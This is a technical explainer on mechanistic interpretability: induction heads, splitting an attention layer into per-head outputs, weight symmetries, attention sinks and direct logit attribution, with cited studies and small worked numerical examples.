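# Induction heads and the study of single attention heads: what one head's output can and cannot show

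## Attention heads and the induction pattern

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Heads carry information from one place in a text to another, and a large model has thousands of them. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to explain parts of these models by isolating a single head and stating what it does. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the computations inside a trained network. The best-known result is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Findings about single heads are easy to over-read, because even a striking pattern of behaviour may not show how much a head affects the model's output, or why.

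### From a token to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and, a few sentences later, has "Mrs" again. The model must then predict what comes next.

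An embedding table first turns this second "Mrs" into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and the layers "read" from it and "write" to it.

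Each attention layer is followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the attention step as x + Attn(x), where x is the stream, and then adds the MLP's output in the same way. The MLP stretches the vector at one position into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks it back. It processes each position separately, without access to the others. So if the first "Mrs" affects the prediction at the second, the information must have come through an attention layer. A transformer with no layers could predict only from the current token, as when it predicts "Obama" after "Barack".

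Before a layer uses the stream, it normalises it by subtracting the average of the entries, dividing by their spread, and applying a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues show that most of this can be folded into the neighbouring weights, so many accounts leave it out of the equations. The division can't be folded in because it depends on the whole vector, so a change in one head's output also rescales everything else that the next layer reads.

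After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding 1 to the logit of "Dursley" therefore multiplies its odds against any other single token by about 2.7.

### What one head computes

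We write x_i for the normalised stream at the current position i, and x_j for the stream at a position j that the head may read, either i or any earlier position. The head then does the following.

1. It multiplies the current vector by its query weights to get a short vector, the query: q_i = W_Q x_i.
2. It multiplies each vector it may read by its key weights: k_j = W_K x_j.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides these scores by the square root of the key's length d, and softmax turns them into weights that sum to 1. The weights are the attention pattern: A_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d).
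4. It multiplies each vector it may read by its value weights: v_j = W_V x_j.
5. It averages the values, using the attention pattern as weights, to get the weighted value vector: z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
6. It multiplies the result by its output weights, which bring it back to the length of the residual stream: o_i = W_O z_i. This is the head output, and the model adds it to the stream.

For example, if three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after division, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and z is 0.67 times the first value vector plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the value and output weights determine what it writes once it attends there.

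An attention layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, used eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. The paper explains that a single head has to average over everything it attends to, while several heads can draw different information from different positions at the same time. Because each head's vectors are short, eight heads take about as much computation as one full-sized head. Both that paper and *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describe the layer as joining the heads' z vectors end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix, which is equivalent to adding up the separate head outputs.

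Newer designs change some of the parts. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values. Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP with many, and each token passes through only a few of them.

### Why researchers took the head as their unit

Researchers can plot where each attention head in a model attends and switch off any head. Three studies from 2019 did this at scale. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied the 144 heads of BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. For each word, they took the other word a head attended to most as that head's guess at a grammatical relation. One head linked direct objects to their verbs 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for the best fixed-position rule, such as "always pick the word two places to the left". Another linked determiners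 to their nouns 94.3 percent of the time, against 51.7 percent for the best such rule. No head was good at syntax in general; the best scored 34.5 against a baseline of 26.3. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found heads in translation models that attend to the neighbouring word, heads that follow particular grammatical relations, and one first-layer head that favours the rarest words in the sentence. They then removed 38 of the 48 heads in one model's encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, which lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable roles were removed last. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from another translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 heads in its encoder made a statistically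 significant difference when removed, and in four of those cases the score improved.

A head may be dispensable only while the others remain, so successful pruning does not show that most heads do nothing. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so the surviving heads could adjust. Michel and colleagues did no retraining, and when they removed heads together instead of singly, they could remove only about 20 percent in the translation model and 40 percent in BERT before performance dropped sharply. More recent work is consistent with this. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention in which one can prune the surplus heads and keep roughly one for each hidden feature of the data. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) points to evidence that some heads help and others interfere,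 and that a head's effect can vary with its context.

### The induction head

The 2019 studies showed where heads attend and how much a model's performance drops when they are removed. Elhage and colleagues then studied how a head comes to attend where it does, using very small transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLPs. Unlike the two-layer models, the one-layer models worked much like lookup tables. A head would raise the probability of a particular next token based on the current token and one earlier token. For example, if "keep" had appeared earlier and the current token was "in", "mind" became more likely.

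At the second "Mrs", an induction head attends to "Dursley", the token after the first "Mrs", and raises its logit. In general, after [A][B] ... [A], the head attends to the earlier [B] and makes the model more likely to output [B] again. Real tokenisers split "Dursley" into pieces, and the head then does the same thing piece by piece. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads in these small models attend to a marker at the start of the text and add almost nothing.

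A single head cannot produce the induction pattern alone. Its attention score between two positions depends only on the residual stream at those positions, and the embedding of "Dursley" contains no information about the "Mrs" before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has to write that information into the stream at "Dursley", where the induction head uses it to compute its keys. This is why ordinary transformers with a single attention layer have no induction heads.

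The finding drew attention partly because the rule holds whatever A and B are, even for random tokens, which researchers now use to score heads for induction. A network that follows such a rule is running a small algorithm, and people arguing over whether neural networks "understand" anything have cited it as a concrete middle case. The larger reason was *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), published less than three months later. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and reported that, in every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training. During the same short period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of that ability in models of any size, but called their evidence for large models mainly correlational.

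Olsson and colleagues also illustrate what changes in that window with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The model gets much better at finishing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". An induction head would produce exactly this error, though they offer the single paragraph only as an illustration.

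### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is when a model uses material in its prompt to predict better, without any change to its weights. People measure it in two ways, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

The first way tracks how the loss changes along a text. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Later tokens have more text before them and tend to have lower loss. Olsson and colleagues define their score as the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. In their models, the score was below 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) before the window in which induction heads form, and about 0.4 afterwards. A score of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as much probability at the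 500th position as at the 50th.

The second meaning, which GPT-3 made famous, is few-shot learning. The prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the test is whether the model gets the next one right.

Olsson and colleagues chose the first measure because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks, but they concede that it does not isolate any specific behaviour. Loss can fall because of recurring names, a settled topic, a consistent style and many other things, while success at translating one new word would barely change the average. The choice of measure matters especially for induction heads. Ordinary text is full of repetition, so a head that copies earlier continuations has an obvious way to lower the loss on late tokens. In a few-shot prompt, the right answer often has not appeared yet, so literal copying cannot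 supply it. The claim that induction heads help there is much stronger, because they would have to match on resemblance, using an earlier pair as a guide to a similar new one.

### Three kinds of claim about a head

Calling a head an "induction head" might mean only that it behaves in a certain way on certain inputs, such as placing most of its attention on "Dursley" at the second "Mrs". The accuracies that Clark and colleagues report are also descriptive, and they do not show whether BERT uses the heads in question. Caution is warranted because more than half of all attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 goes to a marker that separates one passage from the next, yet Clark and colleagues estimated that changing this attention would hardly alter the output. They suspect that a head attends to the marker when its usual function does not apply.

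A stronger, causal claim is that the model's behaviour depends on the head, so removing the head would lower the probability of "Dursley". Michel and colleagues test claims like this by removing heads. A mechanistic claim describes the algorithm by which the head has its effect. The field uses "mechanistic" more loosely. Barez and colleagues apply it to any analysis that intervenes on a model's internals to establish cause and effect, but they warn that changing a behaviour by intervention supports a much weaker conclusion than identifying the mechanism behind it.

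A head can pass the first two tests without doing induction. For example, a head might attend to any earlier token that could plausibly follow the current one, based on word statistics learned in training. Surnames follow "Mrs", so at the second "Mrs" this head would attend to "Dursley" and raise its logit, and removing the head would lower the probability of "Dursley". Giving the model a random string of tokens twice distinguishes this head from an induction head, because only the induction head can continue the string without relying on those statistics. This test still doesn't establish which algorithm produces the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues note that when a model's residual stream carries information about position, the same behaviour can come from arithmetic on positions, without the record left by a previous-token head.

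## Splitting an attention layer into the outputs of its heads

Before making a claim about one head, a researcher has to separate its contribution from those of the other heads in its layer. In the standard transformer, one line of algebra separates them exactly. But the separated outputs can differ greatly from what the layer adds to the residual stream, and some of the numbers inside a head are arbitrary. Several popular open-weight models also use modified designs that complicate the algebra.

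### Concatenation and projection

At one position, each head h produces a weighted value vector, z^h. The layer joins the heads' vectors and multiplies the result by a single large matrix, W_O. In the original transformer, the joined vector had 512 numbers, 64 from each head, so W_O had 512 columns.

To multiply a matrix by a vector, one scales each column of the matrix by the matching entry of the vector and adds up the results. The first 64 columns of W_O only ever meet numbers from head 1, the next 64 only meet numbers from head 2, and so on. One can therefore cut W_O into blocks of columns, one block per head:

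W_O [z^1; z^2; …; z^H] = W_O^1 z^1 + W_O^2 z^2 + … + W_O^H z^H = o^1 + o^2 + … + o^H

Elhage and colleagues use this identity to treat each head as an independent unit that adds its own vector to the residual stream. Programmers keep the joined version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

Concatenation keeps the heads' outputs separate, so numbers 65 to 128 of the joined vector are head 2's z. The heads merge only in the projection, where each entry of the result is a weighted sum of all 512 numbers.

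The split into heads matters for tools that work on a whole layer, such as sparse autoencoders, which re-express a vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report early experiments with these in *Progress on Attention*. When they trained one on the heads' concatenated value vectors, each feature had a separate block of numbers for each head, and the block's norm measured how much the feature drew on that head. When they trained one on the layer's output, the features had no fixed assignment to heads, and the heads' contributions to a feature varied from prompt to prompt.

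Some models, such as GPT-2, also add constant vectors (biases) inside the attention layer. Because the attention weights sum to 1, a bias in the values is unchanged by the averaging, so the head writes the same extra vector wherever it attends. A bias that the layer adds after the output projection isn't part of any head's output.

### What the sum hides

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and each head's z is a single number, equal to 1 for both heads on some input. Let the two columns of W_O be (3.0, 0.5) and (−2.8, 0.5). Head 1 then writes (3.0, 0.5), head 2 writes (−2.8, 0.5), and the layer writes the sum, (0.2, 1.0).

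Both heads are strongly specialised on the first axis, but their contributions there almost cancel in the sum. Researchers often look for information in a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the model's internal vectors. If the first axis normally varies by about 1 from token to token, a probe on head 1's output would easily detect a shift of 3.0 there, while a probe on the layer's output would have to detect a shift of 0.2 against that variation. Someone who ran only the second probe might conclude that the layer has nothing to do with what the first axis represents.

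The cancellation also affects later layers, though, because they read from the stream and so receive 0.2 rather than 3.0. The probe on the layer's output is a fair measure of what the layer passes on for this input, but a poor measure of what its heads do. The difference shows up when only one of the heads is active, or when someone removes one of them, because the value on the first axis is then 3.0 or −2.8.

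The sum also doesn't determine its parts. Two heads that each write (0.1, 0.5) would give the same total, and so would heads that write (50, 1) and (−49.8, 0). Knowing the weights sometimes makes it possible to recover the parts. In this example W_O is invertible, so only z^1 = z^2 = 1 could have produced (0.2, 1.0). This method fails in a model whose joined z vector is longer than the stream, and even when it works, it only recovers how that particular model split the total among its heads.

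A different model could divide the same work among its heads differently. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on artificial sequences that several independent processes generate together, so the correct computation is known in advance. That computation constrains only the heads' combined contribution. Depending on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training, a head may specialise in one process, share one with other heads, or contribute to several. Individual heads can therefore look uninterpretable even when their sum exactly performs the predicted computation, so failing to interpret a head is only weak evidence that the layer's computation is uninterpretable.

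### Which quantity to isolate

There are four natural things to extract from a head, and each leaves something out.

The attention pattern A gives the positions a head reads from. At the second "Mrs", for example, it might place a weight of 0.9 on "Dursley". The pattern doesn't show what the head moves from that position. A head can attend strongly to a token and still move almost nothing if its value and output weights map that token's vector to something close to zero.

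The vector z is the average of a head's value vectors, weighted by its attention pattern. It is convenient to record because it is the last quantity that ordinary model code computes separately for each head. It doesn't show which positions the head attended to, since different attention patterns over different values can average out to the same z. It also doesn't show which directions of the residual stream the head will change, because that depends on W_O.

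The head output o is a vector in the stream's own coordinates. One can add it to the outputs of other heads, compare it with them, or check whether a later head reads from the directions it occupies. One can also divide it by source position, since

o_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j,

and "Dursley" and every other position the head attends to therefore has its own share. This makes o the best default for questions about what a head contributes. It still leaves out what the rest of the model does with the contribution. A head might write a long vector in a direction that no later layer uses.

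Multiplying o by the unembedding matrix gives the head's effect on the logits, or how much it raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. This effect is the easiest of the four to interpret, but it includes only the direct route from the head to the output. A previous-token head could score close to zero even though the induction head could not work without it.

### Two freedoms in the weights

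Some of what one finds inside a head depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If B is any invertible matrix with as many rows and columns as z has entries, we can replace the head's value weights W_V with B W_V and its output weights W_O with W_O B⁻¹ without changing the model's predictions on any input. Each value vector v becomes Bv, and z becomes Bz because averaging is linear. The head's output is then W_O B⁻¹ B z = W_O z, the same as before.

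For example, let z = (2, 1), and let B turn any vector (a, b) into (a, a − 2b). The new z is (2, 0), so the second coordinate has changed from 1 to 0 even though the model behaves identically. A single coordinate of z therefore means nothing by itself. If someone finds that the second number in a head's z is high for plural nouns, they have learned about one direction out of infinitely many, and nothing in the architecture singles out that direction.

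Even the length of z is arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the simplest case, in which B multiplies everything by a constant. A constant of 10 makes z ten times longer and leaves o unchanged. Scaling the queries up and the keys down by the same factor also leaves o unchanged, but it can change the size of a head's gradients and therefore any ranking of heads by gradient size.

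The choice of basis affects comparisons between heads even more, because each head has its own B. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) criticises earlier work for measuring the cosine similarity between internal vectors of different heads, which changes with the basis chosen inside each head. The directions of the residual stream that a head can read from or write to don't depend on that choice, so comparing heads there is safer.

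The stream's coordinates are also arbitrary, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, does not change the model's behaviour. But this rotation applies to all heads at once, so it preserves the lengths of their outputs and the angles between them. The "first axis" in the cancellation example therefore has to stand for a direction with some independent meaning, such as the one that raises the logit of "Dursley".

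Queries and keys have a similar freedom, but most current models restrict it by using rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that under this embedding the only changes of basis that preserve the attention pattern are those that rotate or rescale each pair of coordinates separately. The values and outputs keep their full freedom because the rotation is not applied to them.

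A second freedom concerns the boundary between heads. Suppose that heads 1 and 2 have the same attention pattern A on every input, and write W_OV^h for the product W_O^h W_V^h. Then

o^1_i + o^2_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_OV^1 + W_OV^2) x_j,

and only the sum of the two OV matrices has any effect. One can move part of the first matrix into the second, which changes both heads' outputs and leaves the layer's output alone. In effect, the pair is one head of twice the width, and the first freedom applies to the wide head as a whole.

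*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) gives the simplest case. A single head is equivalent to two heads with the same attention pattern, one with α times the original OV matrix and the other with 1 − α times, for any number α. If α is 3, a head that writes (1, 0) becomes a head that writes (3, 0) and another that writes (−2, 0). So if two heads cancel and their attention patterns match, the cancellation may come only from an odd way of dividing up a single head.

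*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) covers attention layers where all the heads have different QK matrices and the QK and OV matrices have the highest rank their sizes allow. It proves that if two sets of weights for such a layer compute the same function, they can differ only in the order of the heads and in changes of basis within each head. A typical trained layer meets these conditions, so its function determines each head's QK and OV matrices. This is a good reason to study those products instead of the four separate weight matrices.

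The proof assumes that the two sets of weights agree on every possible input, however, and real text covers only a small part of that range. If one moves a matrix M from head 2 to head 1, the layer's output changes by

Σ_j (A^1_ij − A^2_ij) M x_j,

which is small whenever the two patterns nearly agree. The boundary between such heads is close to arbitrary in practice. This does come up, because a single head's value vector has limited room, and Elhage and colleagues remark that a model will sometimes devote a second head to a pattern it already has. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It breaks the weights of attention layers into learned components that may ignore head boundaries. Most of the query and key components had weight in every head and none sat in just one, though the paper calls this only weak evidence that the computation spans heads.

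### What current models change

The identity for splitting a layer assumes that each head has its own values and that the model adds the projected result directly to the residual stream. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025), a survey of open-weight models updated through April 2026, describes many models that violate one or both assumptions.

| Models | Keys and values | Normalises the attention output before adding it |
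|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and 13B, Olmo 3 7B | Separate for each head | Yes |
| Olmo 3 32B, Gemma 3 | One set for each group of heads | Yes |
| Llama 4, Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.1, gpt-oss | One set for each group of heads | No |
| DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Mistral 3 Large | Stored in compressed form | No |

In grouped-query attention, the heads in a group share keys and values. If head h belongs to group g(h), then z^h_i = Σ_j A^h_ij v_j^g(h). Each head keeps its own queries, attention pattern and block of W_O, so the head outputs still add up exactly. However, a researcher cannot change the keys or values of one head alone, because an edit to either affects every head in the group. The heads in a group also share the basis B, so their z vectors use the same coordinates, although the choice of coordinates is still arbitrary.

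DeepSeek V3 and models that follow its design use multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values into a shorter vector for storage and expands them again before use. The split into heads works as usual after the expansion, but editing the compressed vector can affect every head in the layer.

Normalising the attention output undermines the idea that heads simply add up more than the previous change does. In the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, the layer sums the head outputs, divides the sum by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry), applies a learned scale, and then adds the result to the stream. This normalisation is meant to keep training stable. *Peri-LN* (2025) and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) place OLMo 2 in the same class as Gemma 2, whose layers normalise both their input and their output. According to *LayerRoPE*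 (2026) and Raschka, OLMo 2 normalises only the output, but the consequence for splitting heads is the same.

If a is the sum of the head outputs and γ is the learned scale, the layer adds γ ⊙ a / RMS(a), where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Head h, with output o^h, contributes γ ⊙ o^h / RMS(a). These contributions still add up to the total, but each one depends on every head in the layer through RMS(a). *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives this form for Gemma 2.

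With the two heads from before, and leaving out the learned scale, the sum (0.2, 1.0) has a root mean square of 0.72. The layer therefore adds (0.28, 1.39), made up of (4.16, 0.69) from head 1 and (−3.88, 0.69) from head 2. If we remove head 2, the sum is (3.0, 0.5), its root mean square is 2.15, and the layer adds (1.39, 0.23). Head 1 computes the same output as before, but its contribution on the first axis drops from 4.16 to 1.39. Removing head 2 therefore changes the first axis by 1.12, rather than the 3.88 we would expect from its share.

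The size of the layer's total contribution is also nearly fixed. If both heads wrote vectors a tenth as long, the layer would still add (0.28, 1.39). In such a model, the length of o alone doesn't show whether a head matters, because a short output has a large effect when the rest of the layer's output is small or cancels out.

Normalisation inside a head is less of a problem. Qwen3 and OLMo 2 normalise queries and keys, which affects where a head attends, but the layer's output is still the sum of its heads' outputs. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides each query or key by its own denominator. The Differential Transformer, as *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) describes it, normalises each head separately, so no head's scale depends on another's.

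Two further changes act inside a head. In Qwen3-Next, where only a quarter of the layers are attention layers, those layers multiply the result of attention by a gate, usually with a separate value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. The heads' outputs still add up, but a gate that acts on single coordinates rules out most changes of basis, so a coordinate of z is more likely to be meaningful there. In gpt-oss, each head has a learned extra score, called a sink, that is included in the softmax but doesn't correspond to a token. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the sink has a score of 2, the positions get weights of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and the sink gets the other 0.40, which adds nothing to the output. Because the weights on real tokens don't have to sum to 1, the head can write almost nothing without having to attend to a harmless token.

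Even a model that adds its attention output to the residual stream unchanged normalises the stream once more before the unembedding. A head with output o directly contributes W_U (γ ⊙ o) / σ to the logits, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, γ is now the final normalisation's scale, and σ is the root mean square of the final stream. For a given input, we can hold σ at the value it had and divide the logits exactly among the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and any biases.

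The same head output therefore adds different amounts to a logit on different inputs. If W_U (γ ⊙ o) is 8 for "Dursley", the head raises that logit by 2 when σ is 4 and by 1 when σ is 8. The share also doesn't predict exactly what would happen without the head, because removing the head changes σ. In a large model, one head is usually a small part of the final stream, so the error from holding σ fixed is small, but it grows when a head writes an unusually long vector.

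Layers that normalise their input raise the same difficulty earlier in the model. *Three-Phase Transformer* cites a proof by Menary and colleagues (2024) that otherwise independent parts of the stream interfere with one another through the shared denominator. Elhage and colleagues treat each denominator as a variable weight on everything that passes through it, and warn that this makes it hard to compare the importance of routes through different layers.

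## Reading where a head attends and what it writes

Once a researcher has separated a head from its layer, the simplest way to study it is to run the unmodified model on some text. The researcher can plot where the head attends, work out from its weights what it copies, convert its output into logits, or break its attention scores into parts. None of these readings shows that the model depends on the head, but they usually supply the hypotheses that later experiments test.

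### Attention patterns and resting positions

The attention pattern for a whole text is a grid, with a row for each current position and a column for each position the head may read. On repeated text, an induction head produces a diagonal stripe, because each token in the second copy attends to the token after its counterpart in the first.

Many heads mostly produce a vertical stripe instead, often in the first column. Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head that finds no match must still attend somewhere. A position that collects this attention is called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that 80 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks, and argues that sinks are useful because inactive heads keep a deep model from blending its positions too much. Leaving the first column out of the plot doesn't remove every sink, since they also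 form elsewhere. In one model examined in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), two formatting tokens look ordinary until layer 22, after which their residual vectors become extremely long and their value vectors short, like those of the first token.

A better correction is to weight the pattern by how much the head moves from each position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure

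A_ij ‖W_O v_j‖,

which is the length of position j's share of the head output. Suppose a head finds no match and puts a weight of 0.9 on the first token, whose projected value has a length of 0.1, and 0.1 on a word whose projected value has a length of 4. The raw pattern suggests that the head reads almost entirely from the first token, but the weighted sizes are 0.09 and 0.4.

Elhage and colleagues plot A_ij ‖v_j‖, which they call the value-weighted attention pattern. This quantity leaves out the output weights, so it depends on the arbitrary choice of coordinates inside the head. Taking the norm after the output projection removes this dependence.

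Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to BERT, using the same texts as Clark and colleagues. The separator marker receives much of BERT's attention but contributed little. Its attention weight and the length of its projected value had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heavy attention tended to go with short vectors. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. The marker's small contribution supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that a head attends to the marker when the head's function does not apply. BERT also moved shorter vectors from common words than from rare ones, a tendency hardly visible in the attention weights.

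However, a head can attend to a sink and still write something that affects the model's output. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal. Others had values of ordinary length, and the head wrote nearly the same substantial vector at every position that attended to them. Setting the short values to zero hardly changed the model's final representation of the image, but removing the contribution of the other kind did change it. The two kinds look the same in an attention plot. Fesser and colleagues did not test language models, but their result is a reason to check the values before assuming that a vertical stripe means the head is idle.

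Value weighting still measures only length. Long vectors from two positions can point in opposite directions and cancel when the head adds them up.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already debating in 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that they mostly don't. Their main models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word while updating an internal state, followed by a single attention layer that averages those states. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, heavily weighted words should also matter by other measures, and different weights should produce different predictions.

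Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably match other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not always change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the gradient of the output with respect to that word was about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was about 0.3 when they instead measured importance by deleting one word at a time and recording the change in output. For one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but the output stayed the same when they moved the attention to "was".

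Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the replacement test because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the original one false. They added that some of the tasks hardly needed attention, so the weights could explain little about the model's performance on them. On one news dataset, a model forced to attend equally to every word scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for the normal model.

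Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights. This often worked, which they conceded should concern anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention. But the substitute weights were generally less useful when fixed in a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the substitutes. The original weights therefore did contain information about which words mattered, even though the model could have made the same predictions with different weights.

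Elhage and colleagues argue that in transformers without MLPs, the attention pattern of a head acting alone shows which tokens it draws on, and one can calculate the head's effect on the logits exactly. Patterns become misleading when one head uses another's output. At the second "Mrs", for example, an induction head attends to "Dursley", which correctly shows where the prediction comes from. But the head attends there because of the first "Mrs", which it may not attend to at all. The previous-token head's pattern is just as incomplete, because it doesn't show that an induction head will use what the previous-token head writes.

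One of Jain and Wallace's own results fits this account. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that handled each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. In that network, the vector at "waste" contains information only about that word. In a recurrent network, or in the later layers of a transformer, it may also contain information about the surrounding words, so attending to a position is not necessarily the same as using the word there.

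### The OV circuit and the eigenvalue test

The value and output weights together form a head's OV circuit. To express the circuit in tokens, Elhage and colleagues multiply it by the embedding matrix W_E on one side and the unembedding matrix W_U on the other:

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

M has a column for every token the head might attend to and a row for every token the model might predict. Ignoring normalisation, each entry is the change in the predicted token's logit when the head puts all its attention on the source token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries. One can search for the largest entries, but summarising the whole matrix is harder.

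The eigenvalues of M conveniently summarize copying. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens that M maps to a multiple of itself, and that multiple is the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that attending to certain tokens raises the logits of those same tokens. For example, if the combination gives plural words positive signs and singular words negative signs, each group raises its own logits and lowers the other's. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large excess of positive eigenvalues suggests that the head copies. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the weights directly.

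They warn that the test is not proof. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and this matrix:

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | 3 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to token 1 makes the model less likely to predict token 1, because it lowers that token's logit and raises token 2's. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so if they are all positive, tokens raise their own logits on average, but some tokens can still lower theirs. One could look at the diagonal directly, or count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. Elhage and colleagues don't consider any of these measures fully reliable, partly because copying is a loose idea. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that carried over gender, number and tense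 from nearby words, which is a kind of copying even though no token is repeated.

M is also computed as if the head read only token embeddings. This is accurate in the first layer, but later heads also read the outputs of earlier layers, and M covers only the part of their input that comes straight from the embedding.

The separation between where a head attends and what it writes also causes a characteristic error. Suppose a head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at". What it writes depends only on the token it attends to and how strongly, so it raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay" in each place. This also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of one-layer models. Someone who checked only whether the head raises "mind" after "keep … in"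 would miss that it also raises "bay" there.

### Direct logit attribution

The matrix M describes what a head could write. Direct logit attribution starts from the output o that a head produced on a particular text and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, with the correction for the final normalisation described earlier. One can also split the result by source position. If r_y is the unembedding vector for token y, then position j contributes

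A_ij r_y · (W_O v_j)

to y's logit, again leaving out normalisation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these contributions over whole stretches of a prompt to compare how strongly two parts of it push the next token. Adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often report a head's effect on the difference between two logits.

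The method works well when a head affects the output directly. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a model that places digits in a grid. One head attends to the digits already placed in a group of columns. When a digit is present in a column, the head lowers the logits for placing it there again and slightly raises them for the group's other columns. When the digit is absent, the head raises the logits for placing it in that column. The paper also checks its specialised heads by replacing their outputs with averages.

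Direct logit attribution takes no account of what later layers do with o. A later head or MLP may use it for something else, or remove it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of removal in a small model with four layers. They followed the output of one first-layer head through the model by measuring how much of it remained in the residual stream r:

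(r · o) / ‖o‖²

This ratio is 1 when the stream contains all of o and 0 when it contains nothing in o's direction. It stayed near 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90 percent of o. These heads were responding to o itself. When Janiak and colleagues removed o from the inputs to the heads' value vectors, about 91 percent of it was still in the stream after that layer's attention step, compared with 12 percent normally.

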